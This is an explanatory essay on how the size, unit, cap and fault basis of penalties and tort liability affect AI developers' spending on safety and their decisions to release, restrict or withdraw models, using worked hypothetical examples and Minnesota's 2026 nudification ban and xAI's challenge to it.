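# How the size and structure of penalties affect AI developers' investment in safety and their decisions to release models

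## Kinds of penalty and liability rules

An artificial intelligence developer can owe money when its system injures someone or breaks a law. The payment is called damages if it goes to the person harmed, and a civil penalty if it goes to the state for a breach of law that involves no criminal conviction. Both exist partly to change behaviour. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) lists compensation, deterrence and punishment among the purposes of tort law, the rules under which injured people sue whoever wronged them. Regulators can also order safety practices before any harm occurs. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that penalties and damages then give companies a reason to obey those orders or go beyond them.

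The deterrent effect of penalties and liability on AI developers is hard to predict. A developer that fears having to pay a large sum might test its models more rigorously, but it might also drop a feature, stop serving one state or country, or publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) and give up control of them. Much depends on how the law calculates the total owed.

### One harmful answer under four rules

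In a hypothetical case, a company trains a chatbot and offers it through its own app. The chatbot tells a user that two household cleaners work better mixed together. The user mixes them, and the poisonous gas causes an injury that costs $100,000 in treatment and lost wages. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a real case of dangerous advice from 2021, in which an Amazon Alexa device suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug.

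Under strict liability, the developer owes the user $100,000 no matter how careful it was. *Strict Liability* (Wagner, 2012) defines the term as liability without fault, where fault means either intention or negligence. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Weil, gives the examples of harm from a neighbour's pet tiger and from rubble thrown by dynamite blasting. In both cases the victim can claim even if the tiger's owner or the blaster took reasonable precautions.

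Under negligence, the developer owes the same $100,000, but only if it was careless. The user has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. The developer owes nothing if it tested for dangerous household advice as thoroughly as a reasonable developer would and the model still gave this answer.

If a statute sets a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each dangerous answer, the developer owes the state at most $5,000 for one such answer. The user receives none of it unless the statute provides for that. A $1 million cap on total penalties would not change what the developer owes for that answer.

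For a single answer, then, the per-instance penalty looks like the mildest of the rules, and the cap has no effect. This reverses when many people get the same answer. Suppose the chatbot gives the same advice to 40,000 people over thirty days, and three of them mix the cleaners and suffer the same injury.

| Rule | One answer, one injury | 40,000 answers, three injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $300,000 |
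| Negligence | $100,000 if careless, otherwise nothing | $300,000 if careless, otherwise nothing |
| Civil penalty of up to $5,000 per answer, uncapped | Up to $5,000 | Up to $200 million |
| The same penalty with a $1 million cap on the total | Up to $5,000 | Up to $1 million |

Damages depend on how many people are hurt, while the uncapped penalty grows with every answer, including the 39,997 that hurt nobody. A developer could face both at once.

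### Fault, unit, amount and limit

A legislature writing a penalty or liability law makes at least four separate choices: whether liability requires fault, what counts as one violation, how much each violation costs, and whether the total is capped. A law can combine these choices in almost any way, though public debate tends to describe it by its largest penalty figure.

Liability rules that are called strict can still depend partly on fault. American products liability is known as strict because a person injured by a defective product need not prove that the seller was negligent, but that person must still prove a defect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the doctrine has drifted towards negligence for alleged defects in design or warnings, where the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. This comes close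 to asking whether the manufacturer was careful. A complaint about a chatbot's bad advice would seem to concern design or warnings, so even a "strict" product claim against its developer might depend on how careful the developer was.

Such a claim may also be unavailable. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping a tiger or using dynamite, could conceivably cover the most powerful models. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to the list of such activities and typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the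 manufacturer's control. Outside narrow circumstances, negligence law gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may, as Ramakrishnan points out, have no negligence claim against anyone.

Civil penalties can require fault too. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Quantifying Violations under U.S. Privacy Laws* (2021) gives the example of South Carolina, which fines companies for failing to report data breaches only when the failure is knowing and wilful. California's privacy law allowed up to $2,500 for an ordinary violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. Anyone comparing two penalties therefore has to check whether and how each depends on fault.

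The unit of violation is what the court counts as one violation. Many statutes set a penalty "per violation" without defining the phrase. The Sedona Conference sets out five readings: one violation for the whole failure to comply, one for each provision broken, one for each person affected, one for each piece of personal information, or one for each day. The choice of reading can affect the total more than the dollar amount per violation does. When Bucks County, Pennsylvania, put the records of 66,799 current and former prisoners online, it argued that it had published one database and so faced at most $10,000 in punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish). The court counted each person, and the jury's award of $1,000 per person came to more than $60 million. Under a different statute, a federal appeals court counted one violation when a sender faxed the same letter to 4,500 people.

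In the cleaning-products example, at $5,000 a unit, the maximum penalty is $5,000 if the unit is the release of the model, $150,000 if it is each day the fault persisted, and $200 million if it is each answer. The Sedona Conference thinks that counting the whole episode as one violation, though simple, would almost certainly defeat the purpose of a per-violation sum, because the total would be too small to deter anyone or compensate the people affected. The choice of unit matters more than usual for AI because one flaw in one model can recur in a very large number of conversations.

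A statute may fix the amount of a penalty or set only a maximum. The federal definition of a civil monetary penalty in eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* covers both. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a 2026 ban on "nudification" services, which turn pictures of real people into realistic nudes, sets a maximum of $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". The actual penalty for each one may be far lower, but the statute does not cap the total. Ten unlawful uses expose a company to as much as $5 million, and a thousand to as much as $500 million. The case tracker AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as "$500,000 per violation", omitting that this is a maximum.

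Florida's data-breach law also uses the figure of $500,000, but according to The Sedona Conference, that is the most a company can owe for failing to give notice of a breach, however many people it failed to tell. The total owed under two laws with "$500,000 penalties" could therefore differ a thousandfold.

A law can set a penalty for each violation and also cap the total. One model privacy statute from the Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts laws for American states to adopt, allows up to $1,000 for each violation but no more than $100,000 for all violations caused by the same event. At the full rate, violations after the hundredth add nothing to the penalty. The Commission explained a similar limit in its model law on the disclosure of intimate images by noting that technology makes thousands or even millions of copies possible. Concern about very large totals is fair, but more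 copies can also mean more harm, and a cap stops the penalty from rising with the harm.

Even when a statute sets no cap, a court may order much less than the calculated total. American judges have cut some awards as disproportionate or unconstitutional. In one case on automated phone calls, a federal appeals court held that $1.6 billion in damages violated due process.

### Who can collect

A lawsuit may well be worthwhile for someone who suffers a $100,000 injury, but it usually isn't for someone who loses a few dollars or whose loss nobody can put a dollar value on. Legislatures address this with statutory damages. The law sets the amount or range in advance, so the victim doesn't have to prove a loss. For example, federal law on automated phone calls gives the recipient of an unlawful call $500 or the actual loss, whichever is greater.

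Few people will go to court over $500, but a class action lets many people with the same complaint sue together, which multiplies the sum at stake. In 2019 a jury in Oregon found that the marketing company ViSalus had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls. At $500 each, the damages came to more than $925 million before any appeal. A modest amount per violation, with no fault required and no cap on the total, can therefore threaten a company's existence without any action by the government.

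Other laws let only the state enforce them. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the statute that replaced Colorado's AI Act in 2026. The maximum is $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A developer's chance of paying therefore depends on the staff and priorities of a single office. Specialised regulators, such as the American consumer-protection agency, the FTC, can also seek penalties. The FTC can send companies a list of practices it has already found unfair or deceptive, and a company that receives the list and still engages in them faces a penalty for each violation.

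These routes can apply together, even to a single image. In Minnesota the attorney general collects the civil penalty for the state, which passes the money on as grants to organisations that help crime victims. The person in the picture can sue separately for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages.

### Who can be made to pay

An AI system cannot be a defendant, so any penalty or liability must fall on a person or a company. This could be the developer that trained the model, the operator of the app that provides access to it (many laws say "deployer"), or the user who typed the request. The developer and the operator are sometimes the same firm, but often they are not, and the operator may be easier to hold liable. For example, when Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger incorrect information about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible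 for the information on its website.

When several parties share the fault, the law needs a rule for dividing the payment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury in which the victim bears 1% of the fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. Under proportionate liability, the rich defendant owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the entire $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. If the rich defendant is a large AI developer and the poorer one is a small app operator with no money, the developer could therefore pay 99 times as much under the second rule, a difference that the headline figure for damages would not show. Developers and operators can shift some of this risk between themselves by contract.

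Colorado's new law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It somewhat favours developers, because a developer is not liable when the deployer uses the system in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or contract for (Colorado General Assembly, *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*).

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in written cases of AI harm, and 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then told everyone that the system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the system's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the affected cases, depending on the method of calculation. That range is too wide to estimate what real juries would do. But if they behave even somewhat like this, the companies that built and deployed an AI system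 will avoid part of the cost of its mistakes.

### How a developer can respond

Faced with a possible bill, a developer can do any of the following, and can combine several:

- spend more on care, meaning the testing, filters and safety training that make each use safer;
- restrict or remove the feature that creates the exposure;
- delay a release, or cancel it;
- withdraw the product from one state or country and keep selling it elsewhere;
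- relocate the business to a place that the court or regulator cannot easily reach;
- publish the weights, so that other people run the model and produce the outputs;
- challenge the law in court;
- pay, and carry on as before.

Economists would class the first item as care and the next three as changes in activity level, meaning how much of a product a firm supplies and where. A penalty can reduce harm either way, but reducing supply also deprives the public of the product's benefits. Ramakrishnan makes this a central objection to strict liability for AI. Developers would pay for the harms their models cause but would not collect the full value of the benefits, so they might hold back abilities that do more good than harm.

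Some of these responses have already happened. Amazon quickly updated Alexa to block answers like the penny suggestion, and a Chevrolet dealership switched off its chatbot after users talked it into offering a $70,000 vehicle for $1. Both cases followed embarrassing publicity, and Haykel reports no penalty in either, so they show only that companies can patch or withdraw a product quickly when they want to. The court challenge is more clearly linked to a penalty. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to stop Minnesota's law, and MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that a federal judge declined to put the law on hold while the case continues.

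A developer can also reduce its legal exposure without making anyone safer, by choosing not to study the risks of its models. Under negligence, an internal study that finds a danger may later serve as evidence that the company knew about it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, and they suggest that legislatures could require such investigations, treat them as evidence of care, or use strict liability for certain risks.

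## How a developer responds to a penalty: the economic model

Economists assume that a developer facing a penalty picks whichever response leaves it with the most money. They worked out the implications of this assumption decades ago, mostly for criminals and careless drivers, but the arithmetic applies equally well to an AI company. One hypothetical example can illustrate nearly all of these implications.

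A hypothetical developer runs a feature that makes 100 million images a year and earns $50 million. A small number of the images are harmful, say fake nudes of real people, and each does $20,000 of harm to the person shown. If the developer spends x million dollars a year on care, the feature makes 1,000/√x harmful images a year. The developer must spend at least $1 million on care to run the feature, and at that level 1,000 images are harmful, or one in every 100,000. Spending $4 million cuts the number to 500 and spending $16 million cuts it to 250, so each improvement costs more than the last. For simplicity, we assume that the developer has no other costs and that the regulator detects every harmful image.

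### The expected penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offenders as ordinary decision-makers who break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do. If Y is the gain from the offence, f the penalty and p the probability of having to pay it, the offender's expected utility is

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

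where U measures how much the offender values a given sum of money. For someone who is risk neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to them, this reduces to Y − pf. The expected penalty is then pf, the penalty multiplied by the probability of paying it. A certain penalty of $20,000 and a one-in-ten chance of $200,000 deter a risk-neutral person equally. A risk-averse person, who would give something up to avoid a gamble, fears the one-in-ten chance more, and a person who enjoys risk fears it less.

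Becker also counted the cost of catching offenders. Detection takes investigators, lawyers and judges, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing, because the state gains whatever the offender loses. If offenders are risk neutral, the state could halve its detection rate, double the fine, and still deter just as many people at lower cost. The same reasoning applies to further cuts in detection, so on these assumptions the cheapest policy is to catch a tiny fraction of offenders and fine them enormous amounts.

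Becker pointed out that English-speaking countries came fairly close to this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they punished criminals severely but convicted few of them. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh. Still, the policy appeals to a legislature that wants to deter AI companies but has only a small enforcement office.

### A penalty equal to the harm, and a much larger one

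Suppose the law charges the developer $20,000 for each harmful image, equal to the harm the image does. The developer's total cost, in millions of dollars, is x + 20/√x. If the developer spends only the $1 million minimum on care, avoiding one more harmful image costs about $2,000 and saves $20,000 in penalties, so the developer spends more. It stops at $4.6 million, because beyond that point avoiding another image costs more than $20,000. The feature then makes 464 harmful images, and the developer pays $9.3 million in penalties and makes a profit of $36.1 million.

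This is also where society would want the developer to stop. Spending $30,000 to prevent $20,000 of harm is a waste. A developer that pays a penalty equal to the harm it causes has no reason to spend that much, but a large enough penalty would give it a reason.

| Penalty per harmful image | Care | Harmful images | Total penalties | Profit | Revenue minus care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
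| None | $1m | 1,000 | $0 | $49m | $29m |
| $20,000 | $4.6m | 464 | $9.3m | $36.1m | $36.1m |
| $100,000 | $13.6m | 271 | $27.1m | $9.3m | $31m |
| $500,000 | Feature withdrawn | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column is a rough measure of the feature's net value to society. It excludes penalties, which only move money from the developer to the state, and counts revenue as the feature's entire benefit.

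At $100,000 per image, the developer takes more care and harmful images fall by about 40% compared with the $20,000 penalty, but the extra care costs more than the harm it prevents. At $500,000, the cheapest plan would be to spend $39.7 million on care and pay $79.4 million in penalties for the 159 remaining harmful images. The total of $119 million is more than twice the feature's revenue, so the developer withdraws the feature. A higher penalty leads to more care until it reaches about $136,000 per image, when the developer switches to withdrawal. Withdrawal prevents the few hundred harmful images, but the public also loses nearly 100 million harmless ones.

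This assumes that each image does $20,000 of harm. If each did $500,000 of harm, withdrawal would be the correct outcome, because even the best plan would cost society $119 million to produce something worth $50 million. Nobody has a reliable way to put a dollar value on the harm of a fake nude, and a legislature that picks a high figure may do so because it thinks the harm is high. The size of Minnesota's maximum, $500,000 per use, therefore doesn't by itself show that the penalty is excessive.

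The all-or-nothing choice in the example is also harsher than the one most developers face. Suppose the developer could eliminate the harmful images by refusing to edit photographs of real people, which would cost $20 million in revenue. It would still make $29 million a year. It would choose this restriction at any penalty above about $37,000, and even a $500,000 penalty would leave most of the feature in place. How much useful activity a very large penalty destroys therefore depends heavily on whether the developer can cheaply separate the dangerous uses from the others.

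### Strict liability and negligence

The penalty in the example works like strict liability. Under negligence, the result depends on how much care the courts require. Suppose they require $4.6 million, the amount that minimises the sum of care and harm. A developer that spends this much owes nothing, while one that spends less owes $20,000 for each harmful image, which brings its total cost to about $13.9 million or more. The developer therefore meets the standard, and the feature makes 464 harmful images, as under strict liability.

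The remaining $9.3 million of harm now falls on the people in the pictures, and the developer has no reason to consider it when deciding how much of the product to supply. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gave the standard explanation using drivers and pedestrians. A driver who takes due care can still hit someone, and the risk grows with every mile. Under negligence, a careful driver never pays for accidents, so they might take a trip that is worth less to them than the risk to pedestrians. Under strict liability, they pay for any accident, so they drive only when the trip is worth the risk.

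For a business, the effect works through prices. A careful taxi firm that never pays for accidents can charge less than its rides cost society, so people take too many rides. Under strict liability, the firm adds the expected cost of accidents to its fares, and demand falls.

The same thing happens with a less popular version of the image feature, which does the same harm but earns only $10 million. Under strict liability, care and penalties would total $13.9 million, so the developer withdraws it. Under negligence, the developer spends $4.6 million on care, which is the right amount, and keeps $5.4 million. It therefore continues to offer the feature, even though the feature leaves society $3.9 million worse off.

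This argument matters more for products that people use a lot, since heavy use creates risk even when each use is fairly safe. But American courts tend to apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is an error. If he is right, the popularity of chatbots and image generators would be no reason to exempt them from strict liability.

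Shavell assumed that everyone is risk neutral, that the legal system costs nothing to run, and that courts can tell exactly how much care someone took. These assumptions tend to favour strict liability or at least simplify the comparison. In the simplest version, victims can't protect themselves. Shavell proved that when they can, and when their own activity level matters too, no rule based on care and harm leads both sides to behave ideally. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, and an ordinary liability rule can't make both do so.

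The effect of a liability rule also depends on whether the victim is a customer. Under negligence, a careful restaurant owes nothing to diners who get food poisoning. Diners who know the risk count it as part of the price of a meal and buy the right number of meals, but those who underestimate it eat out too often. Under strict liability, even diners who underestimate the risk buy the right number, because the price already includes it and the restaurant compensates them if they fall ill (though no payment compensates someone who dies). A chatbot user who follows dangerous advice is in roughly the diner's position, while the person in a fake nude may never have used the product and is closer to the pedestrian.

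*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) relies on this difference. Users who suffer harm can switch to a competitor, but third parties have no such leverage, so developers will spend too little on protecting them unless the law intervenes. Weil also doubts that negligence liability would produce the right amount of care. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether a lighter car would have served just as well. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow with AI companies, checking whether they used established safety techniques but not whether they should have built the system at all.

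In the example, the established technique might be a filter that costs $2 million. A developer that only had to show a court this filter would spend $2 million, and its model would produce 707 harmful images. Strict liability would push the developer to find the other $2.6 million of worthwhile precautions itself, and no judge would have to know what they are. This seems a considerable advantage, because developers know much more about their models than courts do.

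### When the developer can't predict the standard

Courts don't announce in advance how much care is enough. Richard Craswell and John Calfee found in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that this uncertainty has two opposing effects. A careless firm might escape liability, which gives it less reason to take care. But each extra precaution improves a firm's chance of winning in court, which gives it a reason to do more than the law requires. Firms tend to take too much care when the uncertainty is small and too little when it is large.

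The image feature shows both effects. Suppose that the court will require the developer to have spent somewhere between $3.6 million and $5.6 million on care, with every figure equally likely. A developer that spends $4.6 million has an even chance of owing $9.3 million. Another $1 million would remove that risk, so the developer spends it. Now suppose that the courts are so erratic that the developer has a 50% chance of losing in court no matter how much it spends. Its expected penalty falls to $10,000 per harmful image, and it reduces its spending on care to $2.9 million.

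Uncertainty also determines whether very large penalties under a negligence rule would drive a careful developer away. With a clear standard of $4.6 million, the legislature could raise the penalty to $500,000 or $5 million per image, and the developer would still meet the standard and pay nothing. With the erratic courts, a $500,000 penalty has an expected value of $250,000 per image. The developer's best plan would then cost $25 million in care and $50 million in expected penalties, so it would withdraw the feature. An uncapped penalty that depends on fault is therefore much less likely to drive a careful developer away, provided the developer can tell how much care is required.

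A safe harbour provides that clarity by protecting a developer that has taken stated precautions, but it gives the developer little reason to take any others.

### Benefits that the developer doesn't collect

Revenue understates what a product is worth to its users, since many of them would have paid more than they did. If users of the version of the feature that earns $10 million get another $10 million of value they don't pay for, that version is worth $20 million. Society is better off with it, because its care and harm cost only $13.9 million. Under strict liability the developer still withdraws it, because the developer receives only $10 million of that value, but under negligence the developer keeps it.

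Under negligence, the developer ignores both $9.3 million of harm and $10 million of benefit it isn't paid for. These omissions nearly cancel, so negligence leads to a better result here than strict liability. If the unpaid benefit were only $1 million, the feature would do more harm than good, and strict liability would lead to the better result by ending it.

This is the basis of Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability would lead AI developers to hold back useful abilities. The objection is sound in theory, but whether it holds for a particular product depends on how much harm remains after reasonable care and how much value users receive beyond the price, both of which are hard to measure. Free chatbots may create a great deal of such value, but a service whose only function is to undress people in photographs presumably doesn't.

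Weil answers worries about innovation by arguing that if AI is as promising as its supporters think, developers will have strong reasons to invest even after they pay for the harm it causes. That is plausible for the industry as a whole, but less so for individual features with thin margins, which a developer would drop first.

### When most harm goes undetected

The regulator in the example has so far found every harmful image, which no real regulator could do. If only one in 25 leads to a $20,000 penalty, the expected penalty for each harmful image is $800. Avoiding one costs at least $2,000, so the developer keeps its spending on care at the $1 million minimum and makes 1,000 harmful images.

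The usual remedy is to divide the harm by the probability of paying, an idea Hylton and Miceli trace back at least to Jeremy Bentham. If the harm is h and the probability of liability is p, the penalty should be h/p, so that the expected penalty, p × h/p, equals h. With a harm of $20,000 and a probability of 1/25, the penalty is $500,000. That amount eliminated the feature under perfect detection, but it is the right penalty when 96% of the harm goes unpunished. The developer now spends $4.6 million on care and makes 464 harmful images. It pays penalties on about 19 of them, for a total of $9.3 million.

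Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply the same reasoning to punitive damages. They argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award these if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. This is very different from actual law, under which courts give more weight to how outrageous the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Under their rule, courts would multiply damages for an ordinary act that usually stays hidden, but not for an outrageous one that was certain to be discovered. They also doubt that large awards punish the right people when the defendant is a corporation, because its shareholders and customers, rather than the employees at fault, often bear the cost.

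One deterrence argument for punitive damages doesn't depend on the chance that the wrongdoer escapes detection. Someone who acts out of malice may enjoy a gain that society doesn't want to count as a benefit, and the law may need to take that gain away. A legislature could regard the revenue of a nudification service this way. It would then be satisfied if the penalty shut the service down, and wouldn't need to balance the service's benefit against its harm. The argument is much weaker for a general image generator, because nearly all of its revenue comes from harmless pictures.

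Hylton and Miceli estimate that the multiplier for the American tort system should be about two, which would turn $20,000 into $40,000. AI harms could easily be harder to detect than the average tort, since a victim may not know that a picture exists or which model made it. But a legislature needs some evidence that detection is rare enough to justify a multiplier of 25.

The probability of paying the penalty also differs between developers. A company that searches its outputs for harmful images and reports them to the regulator raises its own probability from 4% towards 100%. At $500,000 an image, it would have to drop the entire feature. A high penalty that is the same however an image is found can therefore discourage developers from searching. A law could reduce this effect by charging $20,000 for each image a developer reports itself and $500,000 for each one the regulator has to find.

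There is some evidence that punitive damages don't deter as the theory suggests. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations in Environmental and Safety* (1998) compared American states with and without punitive damages on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other outcomes, and found no significant deterrent effect. This doesn't refute the model, because the article describes the penalties as falling on companies at random, and a company has no reason to take care if care doesn't affect its penalties. Per-instance penalties that rise predictably with the number of harmful outputs might deter better.

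### Caps and companies that can't pay

This example returns to full detection and a penalty of $20,000 per harmful image, and adds a cap of $3 million a year. At the minimum level of care, the 1,000 harmful images would bring $20 million in penalties without the cap, but the developer pays only $3 million. More care would not reduce this payment until the uncapped total fell below $3 million, which would require spending over $44 million on care. The developer therefore spends $1 million on care, pays the $3 million much as it would an annual licence fee, and makes a profit of $46 million, while the victims suffer $20 million of harm.

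A somewhat higher cap doesn't help. With a cap of $10 million, minimum care and the full penalty cost $11 million together, while proper care and its penalties cost $13.9 million. The developer therefore still chooses minimum care, even though with proper care it would owe only $9.3 million in penalties and never reach the cap. Once the cap passes $12.9 million, the developer switches to spending $4.6 million on care, and the cap no longer matters. In this example, then, a moderate cap doesn't produce moderate care. A cap does keep the feature on the market, which is an advantage if the uncapped penalty is far above the harm.

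A developer's limited assets act as a cap on the penalty it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that can't pay the full damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 of assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they lose everything either way. People and firms in this position take too little care, and they may also engage in activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full. Shavell's example of such an activity is an electric utility with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

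Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because enough care removes the liability entirely, whereas under strict liability more care only lowers the chance of having to pay. Suppose that a small company runs the image feature, pays out its profits as they arrive, and never holds more than $10 million that a court could seize. Under strict liability, it compares $11 million (minimum care plus everything it has) with $13.9 million, and chooses minimum care. Under negligence, it compares the same $11 million with the $4.6 million it would take to meet the standard, and meets the standard. It would do so as long as it had more than about $3.6 million to lose. Under strict liability, it would need to have $12.9 million to lose before it took the same care.

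Under strict liability in Shavell's model, care rises gradually with the injurer's assets because there is one possible accident of a fixed size and more care makes it less likely. The image feature causes hundreds of small harms that together exceed the company's assets, so the company's care jumps instead of rising gradually. Per-instance penalties for AI are probably more like the image feature example when one flaw recurs across many conversations.

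The advantage of negligence isn't certain, however. Shavell treated care as effort, which doesn't reduce the money available to pay victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence does. This might happen if the small company's $10 million had to cover both care and penalties. It would lose the full $10 million whether it spent $1 million or $4.6 million on care, so the extra care would cost it nothing. Filters, testing and safety training all cost money, so Shavell's ranking of the two rules may not fully hold for AI developers.

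Insurance could make a poor company behave more like a rich one, but the company has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, considers compulsory insurance, which improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they can't.

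Limited assets also undermine the policy of rare but enormous penalties. The calculation for one image in 25 assumed that the regulator catches images separately, so that the developer pays for about 19 of them every year. But AI companies keep logs, and a single lawsuit might reveal every image at once. Suppose the regulator has a 4% chance each year of discovering all 464 images, and otherwise discovers none. The average penalty is still $9.3 million, but the developer now owes either $232 million or nothing. A developer with only $50 million can't lose more than that, so its expected penalty is at most $2 million. It would have to spend over $100 million on care to reduce that figure, so it takes only the minimum care. A developer would take proper care only if it had more than about $323 million to lose. With less, minimum care plus a 4% chance of losing everything would cost it less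 than the $13.9 million total for proper care and the expected penalties. The same law could therefore work well on the largest AI companies and fail on small ones.

### Scaling laws and the AI supply chain

The curve in the example, 1,000/√x, is invented, but it has a basis in how AI models learn. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) builds its model of safety spending from scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's errors decline regularly as its training data grows. In the paper, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it for customer service. Sometimes the chatbot does something unsafe, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the firm loses money through reputational damage or regulatory penalties.

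The provider first decides how much safety data to train on. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety data. The term a covers production and the accidents that no amount of data would prevent, b is the accident cost that data can reduce, and β measures how quickly it falls. If one unit of data costs λ and A is the amount by which the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises, the firm wants a total of

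n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A firm makes whatever part of the safety investment the provider hasn't made. If the provider invests more, the firms invest less, but the total never falls.

For the image feature, β is 1/2, bA is 20 and λ is 1, so the formula gives 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. The formula also shows that care grows more slowly than the penalty. When β is 1/2, a penalty eight times as large makes a firm buy only four times as much safety data.

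The choice between care and withdrawal depends heavily on β. Suppose that harmful images were harder to prevent and β was 0.1, so that doubling the spending on care reduced them by only 7%. A $20,000 penalty would then raise care to just $1.9 million and leave 939 harmful images, for which the developer would pay $18.8 million. It would withdraw the feature at a penalty of about $53,000 instead of $136,000. When developers don't know how to make a model much safer, a penalty acts mostly as a tax on offering it. If safety research made harm easier to prevent, the same penalty would do more to improve safety and be less likely to cause withdrawal.

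In Tsoy's model, higher penalties for accidents raise b, which increases spending on safety and lowers the profits of both the provider and the firms. Tsoy expects this to slow the adoption of AI. The paper mentions providers leaving the market only under strict minimum-safety rules, but a high enough penalty can also drive them out by lowering their profits, as the image feature shows. Subsidies for safety work raise safety spending without cutting profits, but the public pays for them.

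Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, partly because a safer firm has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every firm but it collects only the part of the gain it can bargain for. This suggests that penalties on the firms alone may not produce enough safety work by the provider.

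Making the provider liable doesn't necessarily fix this. If the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees, and safety spending and profits stay the same. If the law adds new liability, the provider and firms have more to gain from preventing accidents, but the accidents they can't prevent make the business less profitable, so they sell less and have less reason to invest. Safety spending rises if training can prevent most of the accidents, and may fall otherwise.

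The first result depends on the provider being able to raise its price. A company that publishes its weights for free can't recover its liability from the people who download them. Tsoy briefly considers firms that use an open-weight model and finds that total safety spending is generally lower, because these firms don't benefit from further safety work by a provider.

Tsoy's conclusions hold under fairly restrictive conditions. The firms are identical, the regulator enforces its rules perfectly, and access to the model doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business. Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes the model less useful, which rules out the over-cautious refusals a developer might well choose under a heavy penalty. The main welfare measure leaves out direct harm to consumers, though an appendix adds it.

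The model covers only frequent, lower-impact accidents and excludes catastrophic risk. Scaling laws describe errors that happen often enough to measure, and no developer could learn the value of β for a disaster that has never occurred. A developer also couldn't pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, so even a correctly calculated penalty would be a much weaker deterrent. Some scholars would therefore impose punitive damages earlier, in smaller cases where a system's behaviour suggests that it could have caused a catastrophe.

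## Minnesota's penalty of up to $500,000 per image and xAI's Grok

Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification, which carries a penalty of up to $500,000 per image with no cap on the total, is the most direct case so far of such a penalty applying to a large AI developer. Minnesota was the first state to ban the technology outright, according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI's bid to block Minnesota's ban on nudify apps*. xAI sued the state on 27 July. The law took effect on 1 August, and xAI changed its Grok image tools for users in Minnesota. A federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October. For the two months it was in effect, Grok faced a potentially enormous penalty in Minnesota that it didn't face in other states.

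### What the statute prohibits

The statute prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, software or similar service from letting users nudify images or videos with it, or from doing so on a user's behalf. It also bans anyone from advertising such a service. The user who makes the request faces no penalty under this statute, though other laws may apply.

The Minnesota Legislature defines nudifying as altering or generating a picture so that it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person didn't show. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person, so the ban doesn't cover an obvious cartoon.

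The statute takes the term "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal code, where it includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast. A realistic edit that puts a fully dressed man in swimming trunks might therefore count. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office accepts something close to this in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which says the law doesn't cover a photograph of a competitive swimmer in a Speedo but does cover a picture of a clothed person whom the software has put into one.

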